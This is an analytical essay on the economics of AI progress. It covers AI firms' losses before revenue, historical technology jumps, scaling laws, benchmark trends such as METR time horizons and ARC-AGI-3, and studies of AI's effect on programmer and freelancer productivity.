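Waymo has gone 17 years without covering its costs, and its rides don't yet come close to doing so. Alphabet includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division lost $5.50 for every dollar it earned. At 500,000 rides a week, that loss is about $315 per ride. This overstates what a ride costs Waymo, because the division includes other businesses and much of the spending is for expansion.

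The industry did have products to sell along the way. Carmakers have sold driver assistance for years, including Tesla's system, which steers while the driver watches. Google tested a motorway system of this kind on its own employees in the early 2010s, but dropped it because they trusted it too much and stopped watching the road. A driver has perhaps a second to correct a mistake, and a better system can make the driver less ready to do so. Waymo skipped the intermediate product and relied on investors' money instead.

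Self-driving has so far contributed little to more general AI. The influence has mostly gone the other way. In 2024, for example, Waymo's researchers built an experimental driving model on top of Gemini, Google's general model.

### Language models before they had a market

OpenAI sold nothing for its first four and a half years. The table follows it from its founding to ChatGPT.

| Date | Step | Main source of money | Sales |
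|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founding as a non-profit | Donors | None |
| 2016 to 2019 | Programs for video games, a robot hand | Donors | None |
| June 2018 | GPT | Donors | None |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Donors | None |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Microsoft | None |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, which developers could pay to use | Microsoft and other investors | First product |
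| June 2021 | Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft's GitHub, using an OpenAI model | Microsoft and other investors | Subscriptions from 2022 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Microsoft and other investors | Free until February 2023 |

OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A cap that high makes sense only if people think an enormous payoff is possible. Microsoft took less of a gamble by investing, because it could use the models in its own products and sell computing to OpenAI.

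GPT-3 was the first OpenAI model to bring in money, but not much. Press reports put the company's 2022 revenue at under $30 million and its loss at about $540 million. Every model up to ChatGPT was a bet, because sales never came near to paying for the next one. Language models were useful to Google earlier, because BERT improved a search engine that already made money.

The bets were affordable because the first ones were cheap. OpenAI trained the original GPT in about a month on eight graphics chips, which a university department could have managed. Costs rose steeply with GPT-3, but by then investors had seen from GPT-2 that larger models wrote better. In effect, each model's results led somebody to fund the next, even though customers didn't. Going five years without a product would cost far more now, about $96 billion at OpenAI's 2025 rate of research spending.

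ChatGPT's success also shows that revenue can be only loosely related to capability. The model behind it was a modest improvement on ones OpenAI was already selling to developers. The company had trained the model to hold a conversation and put it on a free web page, and ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. An investor who judged language models by their sales in October 2022 would have badly underestimated them.

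### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technologies from ships to superconductors. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, then 100 years of progress have come in five, and the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

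It found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead, and ten of them were both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
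- a high-temperature superconductor

Of the 38 trends the group studied, 32% contained a jump of this size. That is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They started from about ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts (AI Impacts, 2019). A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It gives a rough guess that a third of these would pass a test as strict as AI Impacts', which would make the share about 8%.

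The jumps had very different consequences. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years, and by many measures was not surpassed in size for forty years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month, and its backers then took eight years to get a second one running, mostly because they lacked support. But the superconductor began a period of much faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

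Which measures jumped matters most for a developer's income. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Trends in measures closer to what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were any cheaper for the same destruction. If AI is similar, test scores could jump while the value to customers rises fairly smoothly. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years, although the data before AlexNet covered only two years.

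A technology can also earn revenue before it makes a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. By then armies had been buying aeroplanes for years. The atomic bomb had no earlier market, and the American government paid for all of it, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts didn't record who paid for each technology before its jump, so we can't tell from its study how often funding ran out.

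Selection bias is a worse problem for the five AI cases. Game chips and machine translation are famous in the history of AI because they led to today's models, while the many profitable programs that led nowhere are not. Three of the five cases led towards more general systems. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A single case can still refute a general rule. XCON shows that a profitable AI product need not lead to a more general one, and OpenAI shows that a general system can get funding before it has customers.

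A reader commenting on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that the choice of measure and date can change the verdict on a case. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, as the navy's records suggest. Self-driving cars looked like an expensive failure in 2022 and look much better now. A comparison of AI methods in 1986 would have favored expert systems, which were saving DEC $25 million a year, over neural networks, which had hardly any customers.

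## Capability measurements: how large the steps have been

In 1986 nobody had a common scale for comparing expert systems with neural networks. Researchers now score every major model on dozens of tests, and developers can roughly predict one result, a model's error on ordinary text, before training it.

### What more compute reliably buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called loss, is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.054. With the exponent rounded to −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

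| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The more general formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, adds a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly:

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α).

If a model's loss is 2 and the lowest it can reach is 1, ten times the compute cuts the gap by 11%, so the loss falls to 1.89.

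The exponent α is less certain than the table suggests. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that no single exponent fitted its data well. The exponent was about 0.115 at small scale, where ten times the compute cut the loss by 23%, and about 0.032 at large scale, where the same increase cut it by 7%.

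A developer can use such a curve to decide whether a larger training run is worth trying, but not to learn what customers could do with the resulting model. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an 11% cut could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from the model learning to do algebra. One explanation of the curve, which *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes as an alternative to its own, is that a model learns common skills first and rare ones later. If the frequencies of skills follow the right pattern, the loss falls smoothly even though the model picks up each skill all at once. A skill that matters in one sentence out of a million barely changes the average, but an employer might pay more for it than for all the others.

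The curve also appears outside language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes models trained to predict random walks, in which a point moves around a network at random. The power law fitted nearly as well as it does for English, even though a model can't learn arithmetic or law from a random walk.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. It calls these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If useful abilities generally appear this way, a developer may have to pay for several larger models before one of them can do anything new.

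Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of these jumps came from the scoring. A strict test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a four-digit answer right only 6% of the time. At 80% per digit, it succeeds 41% of the time, and at 95%, 81%. When the three researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the scores of the GPT-3 models rose smoothly.

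Their reply is good news for forecasters, who can look for gradual progress while a model still scores zero. It is less reassuring for developers, because customers often care about the strict score. A bank, for example, can't use a total with only three of its four digits correct. Sales can therefore rise suddenly even when the model improves smoothly.

### Three series and how researchers make them

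The Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the ARC-AGI-3 test measure different things. The table shows how the best models have done on each.

| Date | Model | ECI | 50% time horizon | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | – | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 1 hour | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 3.6 hours | – |
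| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 hours | 0.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 hours | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | – | 62.7% |

Epoch AI built its index because a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years, as it explains in *Interpreting ECI*. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given ECI. In its simplest form the curve is

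expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ECI − d))),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 155, and a developer's models improve from 150 to 160. If k is 0.5, the score leaps from 8% to 92%. If k is 0.1, it creeps from 38% to 62%. The same gain in ability looks like a jump on one test and a slope on the other.

Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose like the steep curve. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models went from under 10% to 88% within months. The ECI rose by about 9.5 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 14 a year between o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models,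 which developers train by rewarding correct answers. The scaling law above describes text prediction, so it would not have forecast this acceleration.

An index that averages many tests also smooths out real jumps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans about half a year of progress, so the index can't reliably distinguish most new models from their immediate predecessors.

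METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, most of them in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

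Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 53 hours at the seven-month rate, 128 hours at the four-month rate and about 275 hours at the 89-day rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (the reward-based training behind reasoning models) took up a sizable share of compute.

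METR can no longer easily check such predictions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes with the original tasks and over three and a half hours with the new ones.

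In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review.

Scores have jumped most clearly on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for machines, released it in March 2026. Each game is new to the model and comes with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% at first. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

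That low start may partly be a floor effect, since models could have been improving for years without solving a whole game. The test's rules also have a large effect on scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the standard version deletes a model's reasoning after every move. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize let it keep its reasoning. But the later standard scores, 30.2% and 62.7%, are both far above anything from the spring, so the rules can't account for the whole rise. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him to promote the model.

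### Why the size of a step is partly a convention

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one ECI point is the same amount of improvement in 2023 and in 2026. Even if the scores rank the models correctly, they may not be enough to tell whether progress is speeding up. Lewis notes that on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, the first successes would already be transformative, and a higher success rate would matter much less.

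This is a strong objection to using the ECI alone as evidence of smoothness. It also applies to METR's horizons, since going from one minute to two and from eight hours to 16 both count as one doubling but may not be equally hard. Agreement between the two series adds a little evidence of smoothness. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which matches the later horizon estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both series rely heavily on well-defined tasks that a computer can mark.

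The shape of the trend also depends on which models researchers include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. With Anthropic's internal models included, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

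### How a smooth gain becomes suddenly useful

METR observed in 2025 that AI agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with individual steps. LeCun's calculation of how errors accumulate also applies to a job with many steps, if one mistake ruins the job and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step jobs, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% per step increases that to 90%.

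| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose an employer gains $100 from each correct job and loses $100 on each wrong one. If each job takes 100 steps and no human checks the work, the employer loses an average of $27 per job when each step is 99% reliable and gains $81 at 99.9%. The employer breaks even at about 99.3%, so a developer would earn nothing from this employer for raising reliability from 90% to that point.

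Revenue from shorter jobs can fund that work. A ten-step job with the same payoffs breaks even when each step succeeds 93.3% of the time, so a developer whose system is too unreliable for the long job may already have customers for the short one. This is probably the best reason to think gradual gains in reliability can support an incremental path, but it requires enough valuable jobs of every length. Employers must also be able to separate the short jobs from the rest, which isn't possible when, as with a robotaxi trip, the customer needs the whole job done.

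On these assumptions, the time horizon grows tenfold when the error rate falls to a tenth. If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months. In that time, a system could go from completing 37% of 100-step jobs to completing 90%.

Mistakes cluster on particular tasks, so they aren't independent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. An employer who can tell these groups apart can use the system for the first group long before its average success rate is high. Otherwise the employer gains much less, because trying again doesn't help with a task that the model always fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, though many employers would care about it more than a 50% one.

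### What each step costs and earns

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year, but it also found that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is an example of an expensive step. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that it led one widely used index with a score of 65, but took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average. At that price, an employer whose staff cost $60 an hour would save money only on tasks that take a person more than about 27 minutes, not counting the cost of checking the answer.

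OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week later. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or from larger discounts on repeated input. OpenAI also claims a higher score than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, but that comparison is less fair because, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Fable ran at its maximum effort setting while Astra did not, and the two scores covered different numbers of tasks.

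These are the costs of using a model. Nobody outside the companies knows what each step costs to develop. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, and the frontier rose by about 15 ECI points that year, which works out to around $1.3 billion a point. This is a crude guide, because some of that money went to other projects and competitors produced part of the rise.

The AI Futures Project has estimated that AI revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so one point would add about 17%. That is about $0.8 billion a year for a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, and more than $11 billion for one with $68 billion, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter. If the relationship held, steps would pay off faster for developers with more revenue.

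The fit between capability and revenue is too weak to rely on for that. Because 15 points is about one year of progress, the estimate just means that revenue has grown about tenfold a year, and anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit equally well. Individual companies also depart from the relationship. The frontier rose by 13 points between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which should have multiplied revenue by seven, but OpenAI's run rate only rose from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in the autumn. If the relationship held, another 30 points would bring Anthropic's revenue alone to $6.8 trillion a year in about two years. That is more than a tenth of the world's labour income, so either the relationship will break down before then or the world economy will change very fast.

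### What the scores leave out

Continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it, is one of the main gaps. People get better at their work over months, but a trained model's parameters normally stay fixed once customers start using it. Epoch AI tests part of this ability by having models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a model can learn a great deal within one game if it can keep its notes. None of the three series measures whether it could do the same over a year in an office.

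Scores for physical work have started to rise quickly from a low level. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, released about two months earlier. Anthropic says the new model is better even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If so, general training is carrying over to physical skills, as an incremental path would require. But a simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery floors and the cost of the robot, so the result is weak evidence of progress in jobs like roofing or nursing.

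Models do even worse on work without a clear score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article reports some improvement on such tasks, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

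Naam compares benchmark results with records from inside two AI companies. He calculates that models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the models' favour. Extrapolating from the ECI would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the predicted lengths three or four times too high, which could be because the companies' tasks have vague instructions and results that no program can check.

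Even a perfect score on computer tasks would leave much of people's paid work unmeasured. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be almost AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

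## Studies of AI at work: whether partial capability pays its users

A system that can't do a whole job can still be worth buying if it does some of the tasks cheaply enough. Suppose a person's work on a task costs $100, an AI's attempt costs $5 and checking the result costs $30. If the attempt fails, the person does the task anyway. Using the AI then costs $35 plus $100 for each failure, so it pays once the AI succeeds more than 35% of the time. If checking costs $90, the AI must succeed more than 95% of the time. In general, using AI pays when

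success rate > (cost of the attempt + cost of checking) / cost of a person's work.

The cost of checking also limits what a developer can charge. The table shows the most that this user would pay for each attempt.

| AI succeeds | Checking costs $30 | Checking costs $90 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of the time | $5 | nothing |
| 60% | $30 | nothing |
| 95% | $65 | $5 |
| 100% | $70 | $10 |

The developer can charge more each time the AI improves if its work is cheap to check. But when checking is expensive, the developer earns nothing until the AI is nearly perfect, and very little even then, unless users become willing to skip the check. If an unnoticed mistake costs $1,000, skipping the check makes sense only when the AI fails less than once in 30 attempts.

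AI paid off early in coding largely because code is easy to check. Programmers can run a program and its automated tests in seconds, and they can undo a bad change. By contrast, a lawyer who checks an AI's legal opinion may have to read the same cases she would have read to write it herself. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, add that code is highly structured and that AI developers had plenty of it for training. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI already writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

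### Trials with programmers

The best way to find out whether AI saves time is to decide at random when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did this for 246 tasks done by 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

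People can evidently keep paying for a tool that slows them down. An AI developer's revenue shows that customers think they benefit, but users in this trial were wrong about that. The trial was small, though, the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%, and the tools were much weaker than today's.

METR, which ran that trial, began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI now seemed to cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

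METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9.6 hours each and two take one hour each. If she holds back those two, the trial measures a saving of 4%, although AI would save her 21% across all ten. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, but it also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

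### What happened inside companies

Researchers who observe people at their normal work avoid this problem, but find it harder to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging it.

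The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase had other causes. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

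Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising for months afterwards. It rose much more in newer code than in code from before 2022, where the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, which also used mature projects. Because the gain is gradual, a firm may pay for AI for some time before getting most of the benefit.

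This company's monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. At $856 a month, the tool pays for itself if a developer who costs the company $10,000 a month produces 8.6% more work of equal value. Even the lowest estimate of the gain exceeds that, but the calculation leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing her work.

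Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mostly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer pull requests. In effect, the company limited the work of checking by checking less carefully. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't detect code that is harder to maintain.

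Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, the review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

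Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
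| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the task model with equal weights, even unlimited free code would raise output by only 26% if people put in the same effort as before.

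More new apps have also appeared in app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't increased. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, which could well be where paying customers get most of the value.

### Tests on paid work

Other researchers give AI sample tasks from professional work and ask experts whether the results are good enough. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares two such tests with very different scores.

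OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. By February 2026, experts had rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work at least as good as a professional's on 74% of the tasks. Current models probably score higher.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI models on 240 real projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including 3D models, animations and floor plans. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In February the best model succeeded on 4% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July, up from 2.5% for the best model when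 the test came out. Some of that rise probably came from the testers now providing more software and allowing up to 24 hours per project instead of one.

The kind of output required explains the RLI's lower scores better than the length of its projects does. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person. GDPval's tasks mostly require text and office documents, while the RLI's projects require images, sound and 3D files, which models handle less well. The RLI's projects also come from real clients, whereas experts made up the tasks in GDPval.

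Neither test resembles a whole job, because both supply all the necessary information at the start and the AI can't ask a client what she meant. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if AI scores highly, people will delegate more tasks to it and spend more of their time checking its work, but keep their jobs.

At a 15.8% success rate, an AI attempt at a $633 project is worth about $100 on average, which has to cover both the attempt and the cost of checking the result. The testers set a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5, so an attempt that used the full budget would lose money even if checking were free. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, and on a $200 project the client could spend only about $32 on the attempt and the check. Clients can do better by choosing tasks the AI is more likely to complete. Early successes were concentrated in tasks such as sound effects, logos and report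 writing, and a model that fails at architecture can still be useful to a client who needs only a logo.

Checking the RLI's projects is also hard to automate. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts passed only 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge accepted was inadequate. AI reviewers still help when they criticise a draft and another AI revises it, but a client can't yet safely leave the final decision to them.

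### The tasks left to people

The value of automating part of a job depends on what the worker does with the time it frees. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a job in which the qualities of its tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of doing the others well. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Suppose a consultant divides 40 hours equally among four tasks and does each at 80% quality. The quality of the whole is the product of the four, 0.8⁴, or 41%. An AI then takes over one task and does it at 70%. She divides the ten hours this frees among the other three, and their quality rises to 87%. The whole is now 0.7 × 0.87³, or 46%. She gains from using an AI that is worse than she is at the task, because it lets her concentrate on the others. If the AI did the task at 60%, though, the whole would fall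 slightly, to 40%.

Because the qualities of tasks multiply, two tools can also be profitable together when neither is profitable alone. Suppose a job produces $100,000 a year, and each tool costs $21,000 and raises the quality of a different task by 20%. Either tool alone adds $20,000, so a firm that buys only one loses $1,000. Together they add $44,000 and cost $42,000, a gain of $2,000. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when its quality improves smoothly. A useful improvement in AI may therefore find no buyers until a second one arrives. A developer whose general model provides both at once can avoid the wait.

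Workers can earn more when AI does part of their job, as in the growth models. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many people AI will displace.

Freelance pay is roughly consistent with this. Upwork (2026) reports that its clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production over the year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total spending on this work rose by roughly 65%. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than the year before. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI raises demand for skilled workers, and the higher earnings may only reflect that the best freelancers took up AI sooner.

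Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that clients' AI agents had posted job advertisements to hire people for tasks the agents couldn't complete. The agents hadn't had much success. If such hiring worked, a client could buy a whole project from an agent that can do only most of it, and the agent's developer could earn money before its system was complete.

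### What firms report

Surveys cover far more kinds of work than the studies of programmers, but they rely on what managers believe or choose to report. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of American firms of all sizes using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question.

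The Census figure counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that uses AI in every department, so it is a poor measure of spending. McKinsey's 37% is also a poor measure of value, because a company can report an effect on earnings whether AI added 0.1% or 10%. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, said most of the nearly 6,000 executives in another recent survey reported little measurable impact.

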